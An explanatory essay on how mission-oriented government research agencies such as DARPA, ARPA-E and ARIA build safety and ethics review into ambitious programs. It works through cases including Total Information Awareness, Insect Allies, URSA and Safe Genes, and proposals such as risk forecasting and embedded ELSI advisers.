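# How mission-oriented government research programs have built in safety review for ambitious technologies

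## What mission-oriented programs are and where safety review can enter

A mission-oriented program is a government-funded research program built around a stated technical or social goal rather than a scientific discipline. The best-known sponsor of such programs is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Several other US departments and foreign governments have since copied it. Because these programs aim at technologies that don't exist yet, the people who run them have to consider possible harm before there is much evidence of it. Over the decades, the programs have tried ethics advisers, independent boards and staged funding, and have also relied heavily on their managers' judgment. Governments now also fund AI systems that act on their own, and will have to decide which of these methods to use for them.

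In ordinary grant funding, scientists propose the topics and other scientists judge the proposals. Program managers at the National Science Foundation, a large US funder of basic research, mostly inherit their programs, must use review panels, and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In a mission-oriented agency, a manager starts with a technology that someone wants to exist and works backwards to the research it would take.

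Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the mission also has to break down into measurable goals. For example, a 2010 program at ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, considered new ideas for storing electricity only if the projected cost was $100 per kilowatt-hour. They doubt that the model suits the federal BRAIN Initiative, which aims at "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain", because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain.

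Program directors in this model still consult peer reviews, but they don't have to follow them. ARPA-E collects outside reviews and lets its program directors override them. About half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 had scores too low to be selected by ranking alone. The agency also keeps control after the award, whereas an ordinary funder mostly leaves researchers alone. This means it can change a project's tasks partway through to make the project safer. However, outside experts who might object on safety grounds can no longer block a project, although that isn't the main purpose of grant panels.

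### Four programs

DARPA's roughly 100 program managers pay companies, universities and outside laboratories to do its research, and the agency runs no laboratories of its own. It puts its budget for fiscal year 2026 at $4.322 billion.

A 2022 act of Parliament allows Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to tolerate a high risk of failure. Under the *ARIA Framework Agreement* with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the agency chooses its own programmes, and ministers can direct it only on grounds of national security. The agreement was due for review by January 2026, and ARIA's sponsor is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

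The Washington think tank IFP lists Japan's Moonshot program among the DARPA-style agencies abroad. The program works toward goals that the national government sets, most with a target date of 2050. One goal concerns robots that learn and act on their own.

President Trump launched the US Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, including agents that test hypotheses and automate research work (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). The Department of Energy runs the mission and counted 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

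Genesis fits the definition a little loosely. Its headline aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, and it isn't obvious how anyone would check that. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* urges the department to offer outcomes it can quantify.

### Four kinds of concern

An ambitious research program raises at least four different worries about what could go wrong. People tend to lump them together, but a measure that deals with one may do nothing for the others.

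Research ethics concerns how a project treats the people and animals it studies, including whether patients in a trial have consented. It is the most settled of the four, and a new agency can largely borrow existing rules. ARIA follows the animal-testing policy of UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, and has its own policy for clinical trials.

Accidents are unintended harms from an experiment that escapes its boundary or a machine that fails. In 2011 a DARPA hypersonic test vehicle lost large parts of its outer shell and exploded nine minutes into a planned thirty-minute flight. The usual protection is containment, meaning technical and physical measures that keep an experiment's effects within its intended boundary.

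Misuse is harm that other people do with the results. Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but its results could also be used to cause serious harm. (Defense officials also use "dual-use" in a different sense, for technology with both military and commercial customers.) DARPA's Insect Allies program, for example, aimed to protect the US food supply from natural or engineered threats by using insects and plant viruses to change the traits of crops quickly. In October 2018, a group of scientists and lawyers argued in the journal *Science* that a simplified version of the work could yield weapons against almost any crop species. They added that other countries might see the program as a breach of the treaty that bans biological weapons.

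DARPA replied that the purpose was defensive, that the program would end with demonstrations inside large, biosecure greenhouses, and that it was not funding any open release. The greenhouses reasonably address the fear of an accident, but they do little to address the critics' worry that somebody would copy the method, because physical containment doesn't keep others from learning it.

Even if a technology works, injures nobody in testing and is never stolen, it may still change people's lives in ways they never agreed to. The Congressional Research Service, for example, asks how a soldier whose senses or stamina had been enhanced by neurotechnology would fit back into civilian life.

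Agencies often file this last concern under ELSI, which stands for the ethical, legal and societal implications of a technology. The term is also used for the advisers or studies that deal with those implications. When DARPA expanded its brain research in 2013, it required the managers of those programs to engage an independent ELSI panel at the start of a project. ELSI is broad enough to cover all four concerns, which is probably one reason people treat them as one. DARPA starts about 50 programs a year and acknowledges in *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024) that every one of them could raise ELSI questions.

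### The life of a program

**Setting the goal.** At DARPA and ARIA, the idea for a program usually comes from a manager. ARIA's programme directors begin by defining an "opportunity space", an area they consider very important and underexplored. Genesis sets its goals from the top down. The president gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges. The president's science adviser then had another 30 days to review the list and coordinate a longer one, which the secretary updates every year. The Department of Energy published 26 challenges in February 2026 (*Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026).

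A safety reviewer who joins at this point can still argue for a different goal, or for no program at all. Later, that argument needs much stronger backing. DARPA's Total Information Awareness program set out to build a huge database that analysts could search for signs of terrorist plans. Members of Congress and civil liberties groups attacked it as an invasion of privacy, but the program was already running by then, and Congress had to restrict its funding by law in 2003.

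**Designing the program.** The manager now turns the goal into targets, methods and a plan for tests. At ARPA-E this can take 18 months of a 36-month contract and includes workshops. The agency's leaders then accept the plan or send the manager back to explore further. ARIA publishes an outline of the program, called a "programme thesis", before it invites applications, so outsiders can see the plan while it can still change.

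A reviewer can probably accomplish the most with the least effort at this step, because no contracts have been signed. The reviewer can ask for a less hazardous material, add a safety target alongside the performance targets, or have containment written into the plan. Insect Allies had some of this early safety planning. Its manager said that regulatory approval had been part of the program since its inception.

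**Choosing teams.** DARPA's managers choose which teams to fund, with their superiors' agreement, and don't have to consult outside reviewers. The Department of Energy chose the first 278 Genesis projects by merit review and reserved the right to cancel a selection during negotiations before funding (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). ARIA must vet its collaborators, in proportion to the risk, for the danger that a hostile state could obtain and misuse sensitive technology.

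Before an award is signed, a reviewer can have a team turned down for lacking the right facilities, or can attach conditions to the award. Conditions are far easier to get at this stage, while the team still wants the award. DARPA and ARPA-E can also use "other transactions", which are agreements outside the government's normal contract forms. The agencies have used that freedom to write special terms on intellectual property, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't write safety terms the same way.

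**Phase reviews.** Work then proceeds in phases, with reviews between them. At a stage gate, the funder withholds money or permission for the next phase until the team has met stated conditions. When those conditions are technical performance targets, the gate is called a go/no-go milestone. Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2008, relied heavily on these milestones, and projects that missed them ended. ARPA-E is less strict. Its projects are far more likely to be terminated if they miss major milestones, but Azoulay and colleagues show that the agency lengthened projects and raised budgets more often than it cut them. Genesis also pays in phases, and its 12 Phase II awards of October 2026 totaled $159 million.

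In principle, a reviewer can have a lot of influence at a gate, because the agency hasn't yet released the money for the next phase. But a project can meet every performance target at the gate and be more dangerous as a result. Unless someone wrote a safety condition into the gate at the design step, the reviewer can only offer an opinion, and the manager decides how much weight to give it.

For **tests outside the laboratory**, the agency may have to share the decision with regulators and, in some fields, with the people who live nearby. A reviewer can still move the test, shrink it, demand monitoring and a rule for stopping early, or advise against it altogether. The technology's design is harder to change because the team has already spent years on it, so a reviewer who dislikes the basic approach has few options short of refusal.

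**Handing over or releasing results.** DARPA takes a technology as far as a demonstration, and a "transition partner", such as a branch of the armed forces or a company, leads putting it into use. No single person is in charge at this point, because researchers publish, firms sell, and the military decides what to buy. A reviewer can ask to delay a publication, cut part of it, or limit who gets access. In the Genesis order, the president told the energy secretary to set up vetting for users of the mission's resources and to set policies for licensing its results.

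At DARPA, individual program managers do much of the work of handing technology over, and Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office concluded that these managers lacked the training for it. The auditors were worried about useful technology going to waste, not about safety. But managers who haven't learned how to find suitable recipients for a technology also seem unlikely to be good at recognizing recipients who shouldn't have it.

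### The Collingridge dilemma

A reviewer gains knowledge but loses power between the first step and the last. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are plain, the technology is hard to change because people have built businesses and habits around it.

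ARPA-E's storage program is a small, harmless example. According to Azoulay and colleagues, its entry requirement of $100 per kilowatt-hour has become the de facto benchmark for the whole industry. A badly chosen figure might have become just as entrenched.

In one respect, mission-oriented programs suffer less from the dilemma than ordinary research does. The manager has to say at the outset what the technology is for, so a reviewer has a specific use to assess, unlike a reviewer of a proposal in high-energy physics. But this covers only the intended use, and managers change. *The DARPA Model*, an essay collection, explains that DARPA's managers stay for three to five years and that their successors decide for themselves whether and how to continue the programs they inherit. A warning that one manager took seriously in the first year may therefore be nobody's responsibility by the fourth.

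One response to the dilemma is to give up on prediction. EPSRC, the British funder of engineering and physical sciences, asks its researchers to practice responsible innovation in four steps: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. They are supposed to explore what might happen without trying to predict it, question their own purposes, involve the public, and let all this change the direction of the research. EPSRC also concedes that detailed consideration may be premature in some cases, which is the first half of the dilemma.

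Another response is to review projects repeatedly. In 2014 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended that agencies with military research screen every proposed project for ethical, legal and societal concerns and examine more closely those that raise them. It also recommended that agencies monitor projects and correct them midcourse, consult the public where needed, and periodically review the whole procedure. DARPA officials told the Congressional Research Service that they had adopted a strategy informed by this advice and that it was working. Part of their evidence was "positive feedback" from ELSI specialists, which is weak support because it shows only that the specialists approved, not that any program changed.

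Collingridge put more faith in keeping mistakes easy to correct than in foresight. For a program manager, that would mean delaying irreversible steps, such as an open release or the publication of a dangerous method, as long as possible and requiring each to pass a safety review first.

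## What program managers decide and who checks them

At DARPA, the program manager is usually the first person to decide whether a risk matters. In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who was DARPA's first visiting scholar on ELSI, writes that managers choose the problem, set the measures of success, and pick the teams to fund. They also decide which designs go forward and oversee the handover to the military or to companies.

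Each of these powers affects safety. If a manager measures only speed and range, for example, the teams will work on those, and a safer design that scores slightly worse will probably lose. Managers also help find the technology's first users, so they influence who can misuse it.

A new program needs approval from the head of the manager's office and the agency's director. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, describes the process in Statecraft's interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. The manager pitches the program to these leaders, and their approval gives the manager a budget and a mandate. After they also approve the choice of teams, the manager generally briefs them only once a year.

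The manager watches the teams much more closely than that. Elliott describes working calls five times a week, day-long site visits, and meetings every six months with as many as 200 people. As a result, the manager who proposed a program also knows the most about its dangers, and the leaders depend heavily on what the manager tells them.

The rules about money are stricter. In 2013 the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, found that DARPA's conflict-of-interest policies met federal standards and that the staff it examined followed them. Such rules can stop a manager from favoring a former employer, but a manager with no financial interest may still be too attached to an idea to see its flaws.

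### The Heilmeier questions

Every DARPA program proposal has to answer eight questions that George Heilmeier wrote when he ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* first requires the manager to state the goal without jargon, describe how people do the job today and where current practice falls short, and explain what is new in the approach and why it should succeed. The manager must then answer "Who cares?" by explaining what difference success would make. The remaining questions cover the risks, the cost, the time, and the mid-term and final "exams" that will show whether the program is working.

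Only one of the eight questions mentions risk: "What are the risks?" It doesn't specify risks to whom, and the next two questions are about cost and time, so a proposer could easily take it to mean the risk that the project won't work.

Crootof shows the difference with DARPA's Principles of Undersea Magnetohydrodynamic Pumps (PUMP) program, which aims to drive a submarine silently with magnets. An electric current passes through seawater inside a magnetic field, and the resulting force pushes the water backward, so the vessel needs no propeller. On a narrow reading, the risks are that nobody can make a strong enough magnetic field or that the electrodes will corrode. A broad reading assumes the drive works and includes questions about how far the field would reach and whether it could set off mines, harm sea life, or disturb whale song and the migration of fish and birds.

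PUMP's manager had taken the broad view before Crootof arrived, and had already planned research into how far the magnetic fields would reach and how they would affect the environment. Discretion worked well here, but this is a single case, which Crootof chose while she was working at DARPA. The wording of the question would have allowed another manager to write only about corrosion.

One remedy is to ask managers more pointed questions. They can still give weak answers, but they can't claim that nobody raised the issue. ARPA-H (2024), the US health department's version of DARPA, keeps Heilmeier's eight questions and adds others, including how a program might be misperceived or misused. Crootof's list for DARPA managers includes how someone might turn the technology into a weapon, who would bear the risks, and whether those risks are greater than those of existing technology.

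### The case for leaving it to managers

People who defend this much discretion usually cite speed first. Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older language software that helped analysts find causes and effects. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of it with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well or better on the first pass. A manager with the same freedom could presumably remove a dangerous component just as quickly.

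They also argue that discretion makes it clear who is responsible. A person who picked the projects alone has to explain them and can end them. The first ARIA programme director to launch a programme decided within six months that two of his projects weren't what he had expected, and moved to shut them down. A committee that had voted for those projects might have found it harder to admit the mistake, because no single member would have been responsible for it.

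The third argument is that committees tend to reject strange ideas. Elliott's favorite example is Doug Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse and a video call in 1968 with DARPA's money, when much of the computing world thought he was a lunatic. Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, made the same case to members of Parliament in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), arguing that an ethics committee with the final say would have to be conservative and would settle on the "lowest common denominator".

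Even sensible controls can do damage. The Good Science Project describes how new procurement laws limited contact between DARPA's program managers and potential contractors. The laws put competing firms on an equal footing, but they also cut managers off from the people who helped them work out what to fund.

These are strong arguments about scientific judgment, but they apply less easily to safety. Elliott says that if no programs are failing, DARPA isn't taking enough risks. That is reasonable when failure means the government has lost some money on an idea that didn't work, but much less so when the loss falls on people outside the program who never agreed to the risk.

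ARIA accepts high risk in its scientific results but only low risk in health and safety, security, legal compliance and harm to the environment, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). But the same official often takes both kinds of risk in a single decision. A more powerful design may raise the chances of both a breakthrough and an accident, and an official who is rewarded for breakthroughs may not weigh the two evenly.

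### ARIA's layers of advice

ARIA adopted DARPA's reliance on individual managers but gave them more advisers. Its *Ethics and Social Responsibility Policy* (2024) first requires the programme director to talk to the people a programme could affect and form a view of its likely benefits and its social or ethical risks. Anyone can comment on the programme thesis before the programme launches.

ARIA's leaders and outside evaluators then consider the director's assessment as part of each programme's approval. Finally, the Ethics and Social Responsibility Committee, a subcommittee of ARIA's board, reviews the ethical and social aspects of all programmes and sends recommendations to the board, the chief executive and the programme directors.

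ARIA has since added a group of outside ethics advisers, according to its *Corporate Plan 2025* (2025). They help programme directors throughout a programme, and have also trained staff and helped select projects. Many programmes also fund research into their own ethical or legal effects.

Members of the public, ethics advisers and outside evaluators can only advise ARIA. The programme director decides what to propose and how to describe its risks, and ARIA's leaders decide whether to approve it. When Allison Gardner, a member of Parliament, asked in September 2025 whether the ethics bodies could stop a project, Gur said that the special committee for ARIA's climate experiments could not. He added that ARIA did not want to "cede decision making" to the board's committee either.

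The board's committee has one indirect way to exert real power, which is to persuade the full board. Under ARIA's agreement with the science department, DSIT, the chief executive should follow the board's advice and direction except in very exceptional circumstances, and must then have a clear and open reason for refusing. So if the full board adopted the committee's recommendation to stop a project, the chief executive would find it hard to ignore.

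It isn't clear how often the committee could use that route. ARIA's annual report says the committee met twice in the year to March 2026, while ARIA approved eight new programmes, but elsewhere lists it as considering risks three times a year. Two meetings may be enough to discuss the broad purpose of each programme, but a project that changes direction between meetings could continue for months before the committee hears of it. In its account of the committee's year, ARIA doesn't name any programme that the committee changed.

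Outsiders can demand less information from ARIA than from most British public bodies, because it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Gur told the MPs that the exemption did not entitle the agency to work in secret and that ARIA prefers to "build in public". ARIA publishes a good deal, but it chooses most of what it publishes, and critics have no general right to see a director's original risk assessment.

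### Total Information Awareness

DARPA's attempt to search huge amounts of data for signs of terrorism is a hard test of the manager-led model, because the people in charge had thought about the danger and still lost the program. DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The office's Total Information Awareness program would combine its tools into one prototype, at a planned cost of about $54 million over three years.

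DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) contained fairly detailed privacy plans. The agency was researching ways to automatically record who had searched for what and to hide the names of people in the data. It was also studying "selective revelation", in which an analyst sees only limited information at first and must get permission to see more. DARPA said its tests used only artificial data or intelligence the government had already collected legally. Any agency that wanted to use the finished tools would have to carry out a legal review first.

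Critics feared that the government would abuse a system with such reach, however carefully DARPA built it. DARPA's May 2003 report, which also changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the program's name, did little to calm them. The ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003) quoted one of the group's directors calling both the program and the government's promotion of it Orwellian. In its *Review of May 20 Report on Total Information Awareness* (2003), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to, among other things, testing the system on real data about US persons.

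The critics had a good point about timing, because intelligence agencies were already testing the search tools while DARPA was still studying whether and how it could build the safeguards. If the tools had worked and the safeguards hadn't, the government would have been strongly tempted to use the tools anyway.

In February 2003 Congress limited funds for Total Information Awareness and demanded the report within 90 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also declared that nobody should use the program to develop technology for spying on or policing people in the United States without consulting Congress or clearly protecting civil liberties. On September 30, 2003, Congress ended funding for most of the program's parts and ordered DARPA to close the office. It let four research projects, three of them from Total Information Awareness, continue for foreign intelligence.

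*Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), a report by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, found that DARPA had never carried out a privacy impact assessment, a standard review of what personal data a system will use and how it will protect that data. DARPA had also left the Pentagon's privacy, policy and legal experts out of its experiments. None of the three main development contracts required any work on privacy. The under secretary responsible for DARPA had approved the program after a briefing, without requiring any of these steps. The Pentagon created two oversight boards only after the public outcry, and the internal one first met in February 2003, the same month Congress stepped in.

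DARPA replied, correctly, that the law did not require a privacy assessment. It also said that it was not building a system for domestic law enforcement. The auditors answered that the under secretary had told reporters a successful system would go to law enforcement as well as intelligence agencies. They criticized DARPA for putting off questions it should have faced while the design could still change, but did not find that anyone had broken privacy rules.

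DARPA held that it only develops technology, so others were responsible for protecting privacy when the technology was used. ARIA's ethics policy takes a milder form of this view, leaving governance and deployment ultimately to the public and private bodies that take a technology further. The view has some merit, because a research agency can't control the police. But the agency does decide what the police will be able to do, and in this case DARPA's own safeguards were supposed to be part of the design.

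Outside pressure eventually worked, but the law that ended most of the program's funding came about fifteen months after the Pentagon announced the program in June 2002. The pressure worked because the program was public and had an alarming name. A classified program, or one with a duller name, might well have kept its funding.

### Is the legal structure to blame?

Some critics trace the problem to how the government set up DARPA. The Regulatory Review's *Does DARPA's Legal Structure Lead to Ethical Lapses?* (2022) points to the agency's flat organization, special hiring powers and light supervision, and asks whether these make ethical mistakes more likely. It cites AI-piloted fighter planes and brain implants for soldiers as examples of the work this freedom produces. It also notes that skeptics doubt whether DARPA's ELSI procedures are enough.

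But The Regulatory Review's legal argument is partly wrong, because it calls DARPA an independent agency whose head the president has limited power to remove. DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, and the auditors' report on Total Information Awareness places it under the "direction, authority, and control" of senior Pentagon officials. Those officials had the legal power to demand a privacy review in 2002 but didn't. More legal control over DARPA would not have helped much unless somebody had also been required to use it.

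Crootof notes that nobody at DARPA faces legal liability for program managers' choices. She thinks that is right, because a manager rarely intends the harm a program leads to, and too many other people's decisions come between the research and an injury years later. She would rather have managers feel morally responsible from the start, and have governments compensate all civilians harmed by war, even when nobody broke the law.

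Her argument against liability is convincing, but moral responsibility is a weak check by itself. It works best on managers who are already careful, like the one who ran PUMP. When a manager is careless or too enthusiastic, someone else has to be able to see the risk and act on it.

### Putting a number on misuse

One way to make a manager's judgment visible to others is to have somebody write it down as a probability. The Institute for Progress proposed this to DARPA in *How DARPA Can Anticipate Downside Risk* (June 2023). DARPA would first consult widely to find out what could go wrong with a proposed program. Forecasters would then estimate how likely an adversary is to misuse, steal or copy the technology within a given period, and how much damage that would do. Security experts and red teams (people whose job is to attack a plan) would check the reasoning.

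The proposal names three possible groups of forecasters. Program managers know the technology best, but, as the Institute for Progress itself warns, they may feel pressure to play down the risks of projects they champion. DARPA's Tech Council, an existing group of experts, could make the forecasts as part of its oversight. A separate team inside DARPA would have the least reason to distort them, if its members' careers didn't depend on the managers they were judging. That team would still need the managers to explain the technology, so the best arrangement is probably for it to make the forecasts using facts the managers supply.

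It would be hard to check how accurate the forecasters were. Suppose they gave each of the roughly 50 programs that DARPA starts in a year a 1 percent chance of serious misuse within ten years, and the programs' risks were independent. If the forecasts were right, there would be about a 61 percent chance of no serious misuse. If the true risk were 3 percent per program, that chance would still be 22 percent. After ten years without serious misuse, nobody could tell with any confidence which figure was correct, and most of the managers would have left long before.

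As a partial answer, the Institute for Progress wants forecasters to concentrate on smaller questions that resolve while they are still in the job, so that DARPA can score their predictions and they can improve. For example, they might predict whether another laboratory will copy a method within two years. The institute cites research in which one hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by about 14 percent over a year. Still, skill at predicting what laboratories will do next year may not carry over to predicting a rare attack ten years away.

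The forecasters would also have to estimate how much risk the program adds. If the chance of misuse is 5 percent with the program and would be 4 percent without it, because others are close to the same discovery, the program adds only one percentage point. Crootof's question about whether a risk exceeds that of existing technology raises the same issue. For a funding decision, the useful figure is the added probability multiplied by the likely harm, weighed against the program's benefits.

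In July 2003, after scrutiny from Congress and the public, the Pentagon canceled FutureMAP, a DARPA program meant to predict events and avoid surprises with a kind of futures market. It was run by the same office as Total Information Awareness. Private estimates by a small team would attract less attention than a market, but officials might still hesitate to write down that their own program has a 5 percent chance of helping an enemy.

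The Institute for Progress suggests that DARPA use risk forecasts to decide whether to go ahead with a program and to develop defensive technologies before offensive ones, but it sets no level of risk at which a program must stop or change. Without one, a manager could record a 5 percent risk, call it acceptable and carry on as before. DARPA could fix such levels in advance. A manager might need the director's written consent if the risk exceeded one level, and an outside review before publishing anything if it exceeded a higher one. A written forecast would also remain available to the next manager.

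## Ethics advisers working inside programs

A manager who can't foresee all of a technology's consequences can pay other people to study them. The US government launched the Human Genome Project in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA. Its two sponsors, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, reserved 3 to 5 percent of their annual genome budgets for research on ethical, legal, and social implications (ELSI), an abbreviation that comes from that program.

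Most of the money went to grants for lawyers, philosophers, doctors and social scientists at universities. They studied who should be able to see a person's genetic information, how insurers and employers might use it, and how doctors should introduce genetic tests. Some early grants paid for trials of different ways to offer people a test for the cystic fibrosis gene.

The ELSI program's best-known result is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Congress passed in 2008 and which forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information. In 1995 the program's working group and a national breast cancer initiative had recommended barring health insurers from using such information to refuse people or charge them more. The program deserves some of the credit for the law, but it passed thirteen years after the recommendation, many other people had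 campaigned for it, and it didn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

Critics said the program studied the consequences of genome research without steering the research. The scholars worked under separate grants, usually far from the sequencing laboratories, and the sequencing would have gone ahead much the same whatever they found. They also had no reliable way to influence policy, and in 1992 a House committee called for an independent body to provide one.

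This fault was less serious for the genome project than it sounds. Reading a DNA sequence injures nobody, and most of the feared harms depended on how insurers, employers and doctors later used the information, so a law was a sensible remedy. But when a program builds a machine, many of the dangers are in the design, and a study published three years later comes too late to change it.

### How an adviser joins a program

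An embedded adviser works with the engineers while they are still making design decisions. Crootof, whom DARPA hired to run its procedure, described it in the podcast interview *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024). She trained outside specialists to advise particular programs. When no suitable specialist was available, she advised the program herself.

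The ethics adviser's main meeting with a program manager takes place while the manager is still setting the program's targets and tests, usually before DARPA has funded any teams. DARPA's six technical offices have different habits, so the exact timing varies. Managers could also bring the adviser a half-formed idea, or a problem that had turned up when a program was 95 percent complete.

The adviser first learns what problem the program is meant to solve and which solutions the manager is considering. The two then discuss the issues that will arise during the program. For example, any work with animals has to follow the rules on animal research, and a wearable medical device will eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

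Next, they assume that the technology works and ask who would deploy it, who would use it and which people or industries it would affect. They then consider slower effects, such as the countermeasures an enemy might develop. Finally, the adviser writes recommendations, such as changing a performance target, consulting the agency's lawyers or privacy staff, or setting up a standing group of people whom the technology would affect.

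Advisers inside DARPA can see a great deal. DARPA's *Visiting Scholar* (2023), the job notice for Crootof's post, required US citizenship and a security clearance, and offered work with both program managers and funded teams. She spent most of her first six months on programs that DARPA had not yet approved. In return for this access, she couldn't discuss those programs in public.

The advisers have access to programs but much less power over them. Crootof mentions no rule requiring managers to accept a recommendation or explain a refusal. She told Frazier and colleagues that managers generally either had an answer ready or started taking notes. That is encouraging, but such responses depend on the manager's goodwill.

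### URSA: advice that changed a design

DARPA's Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy program (URSA) tried to help soldiers tell enemies from civilians in a city. According to Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), a drone would approach an unknown person, give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and observe the response, possibly several times. It would then send the video, the location and a record of the person's reactions to a human, who would decide what to do.

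The program's manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, compared this to a traffic checkpoint, where soldiers may have 15 seconds to judge whether a speeding van is full of explosives or children. A stop sign or a flare helps them judge by showing how the driver reacts. URSA would use the same approach with people on foot, away from checkpoints.

A person's reaction to a drone is poor evidence of intent. In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Root said that innocent suspects are often the angry ones under interrogation, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at the drone. He admitted that the system could end up "terrorizing the population".

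Root also gave two different accounts of what it would mean if someone stayed after a warning. He first said that anyone who remained after every chance to leave "would then have hostile intent". In his next answer, he said such a person might be deaf, might not have heard, or might have a very good reason to be outside. He was speaking loosely in an interview, but a machine with software based on his first answer would have been dangerous, and an ethics adviser's job is to catch this kind of mistake.

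Root brought in advisers before he had any engineers under contract. A panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics met every quarter and gave written technical guidance. Four organizations then began an 18-month first phase under contracts worth $22.6 million in total, and Root expected to keep about two of them for the next phase. He told Defense One that earlier programs might have considered ethics only at the end.

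Paul Scharre, a military technology specialist who advised the program, was surprised that DARPA had chosen URSA for this experiment, because a system under human supervision didn't seem to raise many hard ethical questions. He came to think the way the system presented information mattered a good deal. He was comfortable with a machine that reported facts to a soldier, but less comfortable with one that made judgments, such as whether somebody was a combatant.

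A team at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon, worked out what the law meant for the design. *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020) begins with the rule that soldiers must treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A system that cannot determine a person's status therefore has to check with its operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. The operator needs time to review the system's conclusion, so engineers have to allow for that delay from the start. Otherwise, the system may only work at a speed no human can supervise.

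According to Crootof, the ELSI working group also recommended making the system easier to understand, with a more intuitive interface that was less likely to bias the operator's judgment. The engineers regarded much of this as simply good engineering and changed their designs. Operators got more information and options, which reduced the risk of certain accidents and helped the system do what they intended.

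This is real influence on a design, and the genome program's grants had little of it. It is harder to say how much safer the system became, because Crootof gives no figures for accidents or operators' mistakes.

Crootof told Frazier and colleagues that DARPA once planned to test the value of such advice by using the working group's ideas on one track of a program and leaving them out of another. She didn't name the program, but it sounds very much like URSA. The advisers didn't know about the test, and DARPA abandoned it because the engineers kept wanting to adopt the suggestions. The team that adopted the most suggestions was the only one to meet every technical target and go on to the next phase, and the program stayed on schedule.

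This is good evidence that ethics advice doesn't have to slow a program down, but weak evidence that the advice caused the success. If there were four teams and the advice made no difference, the team that took the most advice would still have had a one in four chance of winning. A well-run team may also be better both at taking advice and at meeting targets. Crootof also belonged to the group whose work she was judging.

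If the engineers saw every recommendation as good engineering, the advisers never asked for anything that would have made the system slower, weaker or more expensive. We therefore can't learn from URSA what happens when safety and performance conflict, which is when a program most needs an adviser.

### Safe Genes and a code for a whole field

DARPA announced the Safe Genes program in 2017 with $65 million for seven teams, which looked for ways to control, block or reverse the effects of gene editing. One of their main concerns was the gene drive, a piece of engineered DNA that can spread by itself. It copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so an animal passes it to nearly all its offspring instead of the usual half.

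A gene drive can spread through a population within a few generations. Suppose that one works perfectly, does the animals no harm and starts in 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a population that mates at random. Only an animal with two ordinary copies can pass on an ordinary one, so the ordinary share is squared in every generation. It falls from 99 percent to about 98 percent, then 96, then 92, and after nine generations it is below 1 percent. Real gene drives spread less effectively because some animals become resistant, but a small accidental release could still change a wild population far from the laboratory.

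According to DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024), medical, scientific, legal and ethics experts helped the program's managers and teams identify and reduce problems for as long as the program ran. The program brought scientists and other interested groups together to draft a code of ethics for gene drive research. It also published a standard introduction to gene drives for lay people and a study of how researchers can involve local communities.

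A code can reach laboratories that DARPA doesn't fund, which an adviser to a single program can't do. This is especially useful for gene drives, because one careless group could cause a release that crosses borders, and a country may have no rules specific to gene drives. But researchers follow a code voluntarily, so it probably has most effect on those who were already worried, unless funders and journals make it a condition of grants and publication.

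Safe Genes was also an unusually easy program for ethics advisers to work in, because its purpose was to make another technology safer. An adviser who asked for better ways to limit or undo gene editing was asking for what the teams had been hired to produce. An adviser to a program whose goal is speed or lethality would probably meet more resistance.

### DARPA's visiting scholar

DARPA had been looking for a more general method for some time. In 2010 it asked the National Academies for advice on ELSI, which they gave in 2014. It was still asking basic questions in its *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023), which invited experts to suggest risk frameworks, practical definitions of responsible oversight, and methods that would work across technologies.

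The same year, DARPA advertised the visiting scholar post that Crootof later held, a full-time pilot that lasted one year. The scholar would advise on new programs, do independent research, and help shape how the agency handled these questions.

Crootof's list for managers has twelve questions. The first few cover how people are supposed to use the technology, what else it might make possible, and what training or infrastructure it needs to work well. Others cover sources of error, weak points that an attacker could exploit, and foreseeable misuse. Managers also have to consider the risks of *not* creating the technology, who would benefit, and which concerns will arise during the program and which only years later. The last question is what actions or limits the program should include as a result.

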